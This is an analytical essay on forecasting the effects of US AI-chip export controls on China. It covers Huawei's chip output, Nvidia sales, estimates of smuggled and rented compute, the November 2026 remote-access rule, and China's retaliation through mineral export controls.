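
The private forecasts did well, and the official one was too low by a factor of four. But the last column is an estimate, because Epoch AI builds its Huawei figures from outside analysts' estimates. Its close agreement with SemiAnalysis is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

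Kessler's number also looks more accurate if it covered only chips that China could make by itself. Much of what Huawei shipped in 2025 contained foreign parts. Its main chip that year, the 910C, joins two processor dies (single pieces of silicon) and surrounds them with high-bandwidth memory. Engineers who took one apart found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* describes a later CSIS report, in which government officials said that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies, enough for a million 910Cs, for shell companies acting for Huawei. SemiAnalysis puts the number of dies at 2.9 million.

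An Ascend chip with a Taiwanese processor and Korean memory doesn't count as indigenization, whatever its label. A forecast of how much computing power China has should include such chips, since they still train and run models, but a forecast of what China could make after its stockpiles of foreign parts run out should exclude them. Much of the argument about Huawei's output comes from people giving one of these numbers when the question calls for the other.

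Epoch AI estimates that about 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips for 2026 are 950PRs, which use slower memory that a Chinese company could supply. Another 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the remaining 510,000 or so depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. So up to two-thirds of the chips could be free of foreign memory, but only about one in six has Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even that share may be too high, since Downing reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume. Huawei was shipping some under its own name without saying who had made it.

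### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued the opposite in July 2025, when the United States agreed to license the H20 again. He said that America should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had been arguing for months that keeping Nvidia out of China only helped Huawei. Both were forecasting that China would depend more on American chips if Washington allowed the sales than if it didn't.

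For this to come true, four things have to happen in order. Washington has to grant the licences, Beijing has to let Chinese companies buy the chips, the companies have to buy a lot of them, and their developers have to keep writing software for Nvidia instead of moving to Huawei. American debate concentrated on the first and last steps, but the plan failed at the second. Within weeks of the H20 decision, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials were discouraging companies from buying it.

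The H200 was a much better offer, but Beijing accepted only a small part of it. President Trump announced the sales in December 2025. Chinese officials told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek only in July 2026 that they could buy some, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why, and the total might be less than 200,000. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, quotes analysts who thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

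Kessler told Congress that month that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first approved deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October, stopped shipping them, and left them out of its sales forecast (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, those sales amount to 80,000 chips.

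That is far below what opponents of the sales had feared. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The calculation may well be right, but the sales came to perhaps 3% of those three million chips. Supporters and opponents of the sales had both treated Washington as the only government that could keep Nvidia out of China.

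American chips could still create dependence if China bought enough of them. Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips when they can get them, largely because Nvidia's software is much better. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it had to go back to Nvidia's even though Huawei sent engineers to help. That dependence has lasted through years of restrictions, which might reassure Lutnick, but it also gives Beijing a good reason to limit purchases.

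From Beijing's stated aims, a forecaster could have expected something like a small quota of foreign chips, with a written justification for each purchase. Foreign chips were useful for training, where Huawei's were weakest, but large imports would have taken away the customers Huawei needed to improve. The same response is a sensible default forecast for the next American offer, although only two cases support it.

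### Market share and computing power

By market share, the critics of 2022 were right. In 2024 Nvidia sold about a million H20s in China, roughly twice as many chips as Huawei made, according to a news report on the forum SemiWiki. If Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026 and sells them at home, and Nvidia's legal sales stay near 80,000, Huawei will have about 95% of the two companies' combined total, the same share Nvidia had of the whole market in 2022. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out other Chinese designers and the chips that Chinese companies smuggled in or rented abroad, but the direction is clear. In September, Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had shelved its plans to sell AI chips overseas because it can't meet demand in China.

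By total computing power, Allen was closer. Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's top speed by that of Nvidia's H100 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to equal 23 million. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they are much weaker, so their combined computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of Epoch AI's range. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the gap at roughly 25 times. In practice it is probably wider, because weaker software leaves more of Huawei's nominal speed unused.

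Satellite pictures of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, offer a partly separate check. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, measured the cooling equipment on the buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably there, and estimated that the site has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, equal to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China. Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, has about fourteen times as much computing power.

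Horinger grew quickly once the chips arrived. The timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. The projection for early 2028 is 141,000, which would be a much slower rise.

Announcements of Chinese data centres can give a very different impression. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site and switched part of it on. Horinger has 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts, and at that ratio a full gigawatt would need about 480,000. That is more than half of what Huawei will make this year, so filling the site will probably take some time. DeepSeek's reported plan is easier to believe. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) describes an order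 for at least 160,000 of Huawei's new 950DT chips, which would provide about as much computing power as Horinger. The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Forecasts of China's chip output can also be too pessimistic. CFR wrote that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and half of that is less than sixty times what Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei won't manage a sixtyfold increase either, but a forecaster who took CFR's claim literally would be too confident.

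The controls probably don't account for the whole gap, because Huawei would likely have trailed Nvidia without them and Nvidia's own output has grown enormously.

### Making the next forecast

Where the forecasts were wrong, they underestimated how many chips Huawei would ship, how long SMIC could keep making them at 7 nanometres, and how eagerly Chinese customers would take them. They overestimated China's progress in lithography and the number of American chips Beijing would let in. So a forecaster working on the next control should probably expect China to make more chips than American forecasters usually estimate, and to get the most difficult machines later than Chinese forecasters usually estimate. It also helps to forecast yield, volume, memory and equipment separately, because each can change without the others.

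Yield, the share of dies that work, depends on the size of the die as well as on the factory, so a low yield on one chip doesn't set a ceiling on output. Mizuho put the 910C's yield at about 30% in 2025. If defects fall evenly across the silicon, yield is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. The 910C's dies measure about 665 square millimetres, and those in the newer 950 series about 400. If Mizuho's 30% is the yield for a single die, D × A is 1.2 for the larger die and 0.72 for the smaller one, which gives the smaller die a yield of nearly 50%. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer. Together, these changes give about 2.7 times as many good dies per wafer, even if the factory doesn't improve.

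This lowers the performance of Huawei's chips. A 950DT is about half as fast as an H100, and a 910C is about three-quarters as fast. A question about volume should therefore cover H100-equivalents as well as chips, because Huawei can raise the number of chips by making each one smaller.

Memory probably matters most for 2027. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, and about 430,000 of this year's chips depend on it or on memory smuggled in 2025. If nothing else changed, replacing those chips would require the number with Chinese high-bandwidth memory to rise from 240,000 to 670,000, nearly three times as many. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to go from 5,000 wafers a month for this memory at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. The monthly average would then rise from about 17,500 wafers in 2026 to 42,500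 in 2027, 2.4 times as many. The real increase between the two years would be somewhat larger, because wafers take time to become finished chips and so little of the new capacity comes early enough to count in 2026.

On those numbers, Huawei would ship about as many chips in 2027 as in 2026, after nearly doubling its output the year before. A reasonable forecast for 2027 is 1.5 million chips, with a wide range around it. Huawei could exceed that by putting slower memory in more of its chips or by smuggling in more fast memory. It could fall well short if CXMT is late, as Downing's report suggests it may be.

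For equipment, a useful question is whether a Chinese factory will be selling chips made with a Chinese lithography machine, at 28 nanometres or better, by the end of 2028. The criteria should require chips on sale because SMEE's demonstration machines have misled people before. Forecasters also need a numerical estimate of what Washington will do, which they can't get from the announced rule alone. Licences granted and machines delivered are better measures, and forecasters could have seen from either by the autumn of 2023 that the controls in force were looser than the ones Allen had described.

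## Estimating how much will be smuggled or rented abroad

Chinese developers would have much less computing power if they used only Huawei's chips and those the US government licenses for export. They also use smuggled chips and data centres abroad, and Allen warned about both in CSIS's October 2022 analysis. The controls applied to an American company's data centre in China but not to a Chinese company's data centre in, say, India, because no American export control then depended on where a buyer's owners were based. Allen imagined several Chinese cloud companies buying 10% more chips than their overseas data centres needed and smuggling the surplus into China.

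Allen also doubted that the Commerce Department could keep up. A Chinese organisation could switch to a new shell company (a firm that exists mainly on paper) within days or weeks, while the department needed about 60 days to cut off a customer, even under faster procedures introduced with the controls. BIS's budget had grown, but most of the increase was for unrelated work, such as policing exports of small firearms. Washington's 2015 ban had also failed to stop Chinese military researchers from getting Intel chips.

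Later evidence supported the warning about money. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms. The budget was $55 million a year, while smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three cases that journalists uncovered.

### From hundreds of chips to hundreds of thousands

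Allen gave no figure for smuggling. The first figures came a year later in *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The report described smuggling as happening "to a limited extent" and suggested it might soon grow. Much like a conditional forecast, it estimated how many chips smugglers would move if they tried to operate on a large scale, and separately considered what would lead them to try.

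That same month, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds, or plausibly a few thousand, controlled AI chips into China in 2023. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* put the number of restricted chips already in China at 40,000 to 50,000. The figures may not conflict, because some of those chips could have arrived legally before the controls.

Later estimates are far higher. The table compares them by number of chips, using figures collected in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). From 2024 onwards, the analysts thought each range was 90% likely to contain the true number.

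| Estimate | Year covered | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, October 2023 | 2023 | Hundreds | Up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000–772,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| ChinaTalk, April 2025 | 2025 | 216,000 | 123,000–388,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |

The estimates rise about a hundredfold between 2023 and 2024. Some of that growth was probably real, because Washington banned more chips in October 2023 and Nvidia was making many more chips. But none of the later estimates covers 2023, so CNAS's guess may have been too low even for that year. The early analysts were right that smuggling would happen and could grow. It is harder to say whether they got the size wrong, because a guess about 2023 isn't a forecast for 2025.

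ChinaTalk's figure is a better test because most of the year it covered had yet to happen. Epoch AI's later central estimate falls comfortably inside ChinaTalk's range, but that range was probably too narrow. A forecast should usually be less certain than a look back at the same year. Yet the top of ChinaTalk's range is about three times the bottom, while the top of Epoch AI's, which drew on another year of evidence, is nearly seven times the bottom.

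The agreement between these estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from CNAS's model and Epoch AI used part of the same model for its own estimate.

### Why known cases are not enough

The biggest prosecution began in March 2026, when American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* summarises the allegation that they diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China through intermediaries in 2024 and 2025. Within days the FBI arrested three more people over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million.

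Journalists found another possible case at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that about 50,000 of those chips were missing when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

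Grunewald points out that in most of the alleged cases, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had an obvious use for. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace other likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

Epoch AI added up the public allegations for 2024 and 2025 and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Police and reporters miss a lot of smuggling, so a count of chips shown to have reached China would be a lower bound. Epoch AI's total is not strictly a lower bound, because some allegations are false and some diverted chips may have ended up elsewhere. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors suggested that most of the $2.5 billion of servers went to China, but explicitly placed only $510 million there.

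Super Micro and Megaspeed together make up nearly 90% of Epoch AI's total. If Nvidia really has found all of Megaspeed's chips, the total falls by about 40%.

To get from known cases to all smuggling, an analyst has to guess what share of it anybody detects:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share detected

If half of the 300,000 reached China and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the estimate is 300,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 600,000. With a detection rate of 80% it drops below 190,000, and with 10% it rises to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's full model treats each case separately but gives a similar result, with a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is based mostly on rates for other crimes. Epoch AI chose about 25% after looking at tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%).

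Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of people selling smuggled chips inside China, where reselling them is legal, by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers, with about 200 to 12,000 chips each. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are 75 sellers and about 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, the total is about 146,000. The model's average is higher because a few very large dealers can raise it a lot. This method gives 700,000 H100-equivalents over the two years.

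Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power China had at the end of 2025. The combined range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and its low end is higher than that of either method alone. Averaging two estimates narrows the range like this if their errors are independent. These errors probably aren't, because both methods rely on some of the same press reports, so a cautious forecaster should keep the low end nearer 200,000.

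### What customs records add

Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that doesn't depend on catching smugglers. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

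Such gaps can arise without smuggling. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan, for example, records where it first shipped the product. If a server is made in Taiwan and shipped to China through Malaysia, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to Malaysia. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that can be sold to China legally.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, used prices to separate suspicious server shipments from ordinary ones. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. They put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At the ratio of dollars to computing power in the Super Micro case, that would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Epoch AI's estimate for the previous two years combined. They also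 think that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, nearly nine times the power of Huawei's Horinger site. The 1.5-gigawatt figure relies partly on private data, so outsiders can't check it.

If the 2026 figure is roughly right, the recent prosecutions haven't yet reduced smuggling much, though Epoch AI thought in April that they might.

### Renting the chips instead

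A Chinese company that rents chips sends its data and instructions over the internet to a data centre abroad and gets back a trained model. According to Grunewald, this was generally legal before November 2026 as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was based in China. Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba in this way.

The United States closed the gap that Allen described in October 2023, when it extended the chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. A Chinese company abroad could no longer freely buy the chips, but it could still rent them. CSIS pointed out at the time that the Chinese company iFlyTek was already renting Nvidia's A100s through third parties, so analysts knew about renting three years before Washington restricted it. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an American agency was still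 mapping how Chinese companies were renting the chips.

By then renting had become about as important as smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that Chinese AI companies got 24% of their computing power from chips they rented abroad and 22% from smuggled ones. Its forecast for 2027, as reported by 정 (2026), in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, was more striking:

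| H100-equivalents | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All Chinese AI computing power | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

Renting would supply nearly a third of the total at the end of 2027, and more than 40% of the growth during the year.

This forecast assumed that existing trends would continue. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reported it on 26 October, three weeks before the United States announced the new rule. In effect, it was a conditional forecast of what would happen if Washington did nothing. Because Washington acted, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. If China is renting only a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, that won't show that the Institute for Progress was wrong, and it won't by itself show how much the rule achieved.

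### What the November 2026 rule covers

The rule's licence requirement falls on anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that a data centre will use them for large-scale rental to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster explains several provisions that make it harder to get around:

- It covers any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, so a foreign subsidiary doesn't escape it.
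- Data centres that share work over a network count as one.
- It applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive.
- It applies to a foreign-made machine containing a covered American chip, however small a part of the machine that chip is.

Two more exceptions matter for a forecast, besides the exemption for many American-owned buyers in the five newly covered countries. *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chinese companies can still rent computing power for recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for users, and can still rent from data centres in the United States. The details may change, because BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

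The first reactions suggest that companies expect strict enforcement. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries among those five. Damac, an Emirati company that had supplied Alibaba with computing power, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI expects that losing access to chips abroad would lengthen the time between its major models from six months to more than a year. Moonshot has an interest in how people see the rule, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

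BIS could still license much of this business, as it did with chipmaking machines after October 2022, and Chinese companies could move some of their work to American data centres. A reasonable starting forecast is that rented computing power will stay near a million H100-equivalents through 2027, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 2.5 million.

Some buyers who can no longer rent chips abroad will probably turn to smuggled ones. When the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, dealers sold over $1 billion of smuggled chips in China in about three months, and demand seemed to fall after Washington lifted the ban. The same could happen again on a larger scale. BIS will have more people to deal with it, though not many. According to 정's report, it had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026, then 65 a year later if Congress pays for them.

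### Forecasting a number that stays partly hidden

Nobody will ever publish the true number of smuggled chips, so a forecasting question about smuggling should specify what other evidence will settle it. Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, left this unclear when he said that Washington would tighten its controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). The Justice Department had already charged people with sending such chips there, but Hassett didn't explain whether a charge would be enough, or whether confirmation would require a conviction or a chip found in a Chinese data centre.

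The easiest solution is to forecast a published estimate:

> How much computing power, in H100-equivalents, was smuggled into China during 2027, according to the median of Epoch AI's latest estimate as of 31 December 2029? If Epoch AI hasn't published an estimate, the answer will come from CNAS's latest estimate. If neither has published one, the question won't be scored.

The two-year wait gives prosecutors and reporters time to find cases. The alleged diversions in the Super Micro case, the largest prosecution so far, took place in 2024 and 2025, but the arrests came only in March 2026. A count of prosecutions at the end of 2025 would have missed it.

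Forecasters should answer with a range. Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2025 was 480,000 H100-equivalents, and the trade figures suggest a higher number for 2026. For 2027, a forecaster might give a 5% chance of an Epoch AI estimate below 200,000, a 50% chance of one below 700,000 and a 95% chance of one below 2.5 million. Under the ranked probability score, a forecast earns credit for being close. This range is for Epoch AI's estimate, and Epoch AI could be wrong or change its method, so an official who cares about the actual number should widen the range further.

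It also helps to forecast a few proxies that somebody will measure sooner. Prosecutions are the most obvious and perhaps the most misleading, because eight times as many officers could find more cases even while smuggling falls. The number of American officers doesn't affect the gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records, but that gap will shrink if smugglers move to another country. Another proxy is the price of a smuggled server in China, which Epoch AI puts at up to twice the manufacturer's price. A rising price after February 2027 would suggest that the rule and the prosecutions are making chips harder to get, unless Chinese demand is rising just as fast.

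## Estimating whether the rival will retaliate

Governments usually announce their retaliation, so a forecast of it is easier to check than a forecast of smuggling. The difficulty is deciding which move each announcement responds to. China's commerce ministry justifies most of its export controls on national-security grounds, and the United States can impose a tariff in the same month as a chip rule.

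### Jeff Moon's list

Within weeks of the October 2022 controls, Jeff Moon, a former American trade official who had worked on China, wrote a detailed forecast of how Beijing might retaliate. In *China’s retaliation playbook can’t meet the US export control challenge*, published in The Hill, Moon argued that Beijing wants its retaliation to cause proportionate pain, avoid hurting China, and be deniable. A boycott of American chips would hurt China, which needs them, so Moon concluded that the usual playbook offered "no obvious response".

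Moon listed China's options anyway. Some were passive, meaning that China would withhold something. The most effective of these would be to suspend exports that foreign firms need, most obviously rare earths (metals used in powerful magnets). The others were active, and Moon ranked them from mildest to most severe.

| Moon's option | What followed | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive: refuse official talks | Presidents Biden and Xi met at the G20 in November 2022 | No |
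| Passive: sit on routine business | Intel gave up a takeover in August 2023, still without Chinese approval | Probably |
| Passive: suspend key exports | Licences for gallium and germanium in July 2023, and for rare earths in April 2025 | Yes, with rare earths much later |
| Active: divide America's allies | Japan and the Netherlands adopted their own controls in 2023 | Failed, if China tried |
| Active: co-opt stakeholders, acquire knowledge | China did both before and after the controls | Impossible to score |
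| Active: boycotts | A partial ban on buying Micron's chips in May 2023 | Partly |
| Active: patriotic appeals | No national campaign against American goods | No |
| Active: legal crackdowns | A security review of Micron in 2023 and an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024 | Yes |
| Active: cyber or armed conflict | No armed conflict, and no hacking clearly tied to the controls | No |

Moon gave no probabilities or dates, and a list this long will nearly always contain something that happens. Its headings also overlap. Moon mentions China's Export Control Law under legal crackdowns, so the gallium licences could count as a success under two headings.

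Moon's three goals were a better guide to China's response than the conclusion Moon drew from them. Gallium and germanium go into chips, so restricting them was proportionate. China produces most of the world's supply and could restrict exports with little harm to itself, and it could call the licences an ordinary security measure. The ban on Micron also fits. Chinese customers could buy memory chips from South Korean and Chinese companies instead, so banning one American supplier hurt China much less than the general boycott Moon had in mind. A forecaster who had checked which individual products met all three goals might have identified both responses in 2022.

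### The "muted" response

Most observers that autumn saw very little retaliation. ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* called the first reaction "surprisingly muted", and in December the South China Morning Post's *Normally bellicose China’s meek response to US chip restrictions raises eyebrows* still described it that way. Scott Kennedy of CSIS called it "a puzzle". The analysts quoted there variously attributed it to a Communist Party congress that October, disagreement between officials and chip executives, and a lack of leverage. China had taken the United States to the World Trade Organization, but such cases take years.

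This description was accurate, but it would have misled anybody who took it as a forecast that China wouldn't retaliate. ChinaTalk warned against that reading and gave a precedent: Western clothing companies had voiced concern about forced labour in Xinjiang in September 2020, and China's state media didn't attack them until the following April. A question about whether China would restrict a key export or an American chip company would have resolved No with a deadline at the end of 2022, but Yes on both counts with a deadline a year later.

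The most precise forecast came from Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy. Intel wanted to buy Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli chipmaker, for $5.4 billion and needed approval from China's antitrust regulator. Lu told the South China Morning Post that China could delay its decision until the deal expired, and called this "one very likely scenario". Intel abandoned the purchase in August 2023 because the approval hadn't come. Nobody has proved that the motive was political, which fits Lu's prediction that officials would cite economic grounds or give no explanation.

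### From 226 days to one

*Security Holism* (Combs 2025), testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, lists China's mineral controls next to the foreign moves that came before them. The table takes its mineral controls up to April 2025 from this testimony and adds the Micron case and the October 2025 controls.

| Chinese measure | Date | Preceding move | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure must stop buying Micron's chips | 21 May 2023 | US chip controls, 7 October 2022 | 226 days |
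| Licences for gallium and germanium | 3 July 2023 | Dutch controls on chipmaking machines, 30 June 2023 | 3 days |
| Licences for graphite | 20 October 2023 | US chip controls, 17 October 2023 | 3 days |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 3 December 2024 | US chip controls, 2 December 2024 | 1 day |
| Licences for five metals, including tungsten | 4 February 2025 | US tariffs, 1 February 2025 | 3 days |
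| Licences for seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | US tariffs, 2 April 2025 | 2 days |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | 9 October 2025 | US extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries, 29 September 2025 | 10 days |

Combs thinks China's early replies were slow because it was still building the legal and customs systems it needed, and that the ministry later had controls ready before a trigger came. That is plausible, but the lags depend heavily on which event one counts from. The gallium licences came 269 days after the American controls of October 2022. The Micron ban looks quick if one counts from 31 March 2023, when China opened its review of the company and Japan announced its own chip controls.

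The graphite licences are also ambiguous because they could have been a response to the United States, the European Union or both. Graphite goes into electric-car batteries, and the European Union had just opened an investigation into Chinese electric cars.

China has responded differently to chip controls and to tariffs. It mostly answered chip controls by restricting materials that chipmakers use, whereas it first answered tariffs with matching tariffs. But China sells more to the United States than it buys, so equal tariffs hurt China more, and Combs argues that Beijing used minerals to make up the difference. It chose the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025 mainly for their effect on defence and aerospace. China therefore did restrict rare earths, Moon's obvious candidate, but two and a half years later and in response to tariffs. A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that China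 would answer chip controls by cutting off rare earths would have been wrong about all three rounds of those controls.

China imposed its October 2025 controls in response to a US export rule on subsidiaries, which affected far more Chinese companies than any chip rule had. Three weeks later, President Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a truce. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule for a year. China suspended its October controls and the main part of its December 2024 ban, but kept the licence requirements from April. China had used a new restriction to get an American one suspended, which gives it a reason to try again.

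### Predicting the next mineral

Moon listed types of retaliation. Trivium China's *Gaming out China’s next export controls on critical minerals*, which the consultancy published in early 2024, tried to say which minerals Beijing would restrict next. It gave each of 73 minerals points on a common scale:

- up to 13 points if the American, European and Japanese governments list the mineral as critical
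- 5 points for each of three foreign industries that depend on it (chips, batteries and military technology), and 3 for other high-tech manufacturing
- up to 10 points for China's share of mining and processing
- minus up to 10 points if China relies on imported ore or on export sales.

These are the top eight, with what happened by April 2025 according to the timeline from Combs, who works at Trivium.

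| Mineral | Points | China's share of world output | New control by April 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tungsten | 33 | 81% | Yes |
| Rare earths | 30 | 68% | Yes, seven of them |
| Vanadium | 30 | 68% | No |
| Magnesium | 28 | 88% | No |
| Copper | 27 | About a third (smelting) | No |
| Indium | 25 | 66% | Yes |
| Titanium | 25 | 36% | No |
| Antimony | 24 | 48% | Yes |

Four out of eight is a good result. About 70 of the 73 minerals were still unrestricted when Trivium wrote, and China had restricted seven of them by April 2025 (counting the rare earths as one). Eight chosen at random would have included about one of those seven. Trivium was also right to expect more controls within the year.

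The ranking within the top eight was much less useful. The four minerals that China restricted averaged 28 points, and the four it left alone averaged 27.5. One reason is that Trivium China added its points together, so a mineral that foreign industry badly needs can score well even if buyers can get it elsewhere, which is how copper came fifth. Dropping every mineral of which China supplies less than 40% would have removed copper and titanium while keeping the four that China restricted, but it is easy to find such a cutoff once the outcome is known.

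Metaculus forecasters gave probabilities on two questions. One, *Will China have placed 5 or more U.S. companies* (2024), concerned the Unreliable Entities List, which China uses to bar foreign companies from trade and investment. Fourteen forecasters gave a 95% chance that at least five American companies would be on the list before 2030. The question opened in April 2024 and resolved Yes the next month, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.0025. The question was easy because two companies were already on the list and China had more than five years to add three more. China added three defence contractors in May 2024 to punish them for arms sales to Taiwan, so the result is no evidence about how it responds to chip controls.

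Metaculus' *By Dec 31, 2030, will China impose new export controls* (2025) asked whether China would newly restrict exports of at least one "semiconductor mineral" besides gallium and germanium. Two forecasters put the chance at 78.5%, which seems too low. In the 21 months after the gallium licences, China restricted new minerals four times, or about 2.3 times a year. If such events arrive at random at a steady rate r, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−rt). Over the five years and three months to the end of 2030, 78.5% implies a rate of about 0.3 a year, nearly 90% below the earlier rate. The question opened on 8 October 2025, one day before China announced controls on five more rare earths. Those controls may resolve the question, depending on what counts as a semiconductor mineral.

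### November 2026

Retaliation continued after the truce. In June 2026 China barred exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to ten American organisations, including two rare-earth companies. The ministry called this a response to the US expanding its list of Chinese military companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

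China went further on 5 August, after the United States had banned imports of Chinese drones and blacklisted 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. Its measures included case-by-case review of drone exports to the United States and a ban on dealings with six American organisations (Wu and Leung, *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports*, 2026). China also opened a security investigation into imported office equipment. The ministry called all this "overall restrained" (translation from China Daily, *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs*, 2026) and promised more measures if Washington introduced new restrictions.

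On 9 November China extended its side of the truce to 10 January 2027. It kept its measures against 27 American companies suspended, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). On 16 November the United States issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The Chinese commerce ministry responded the next day. It said China would "take countermeasures" if Washington were to "insist on going its own way", and in the same statement it asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry separately promised "necessary steps", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

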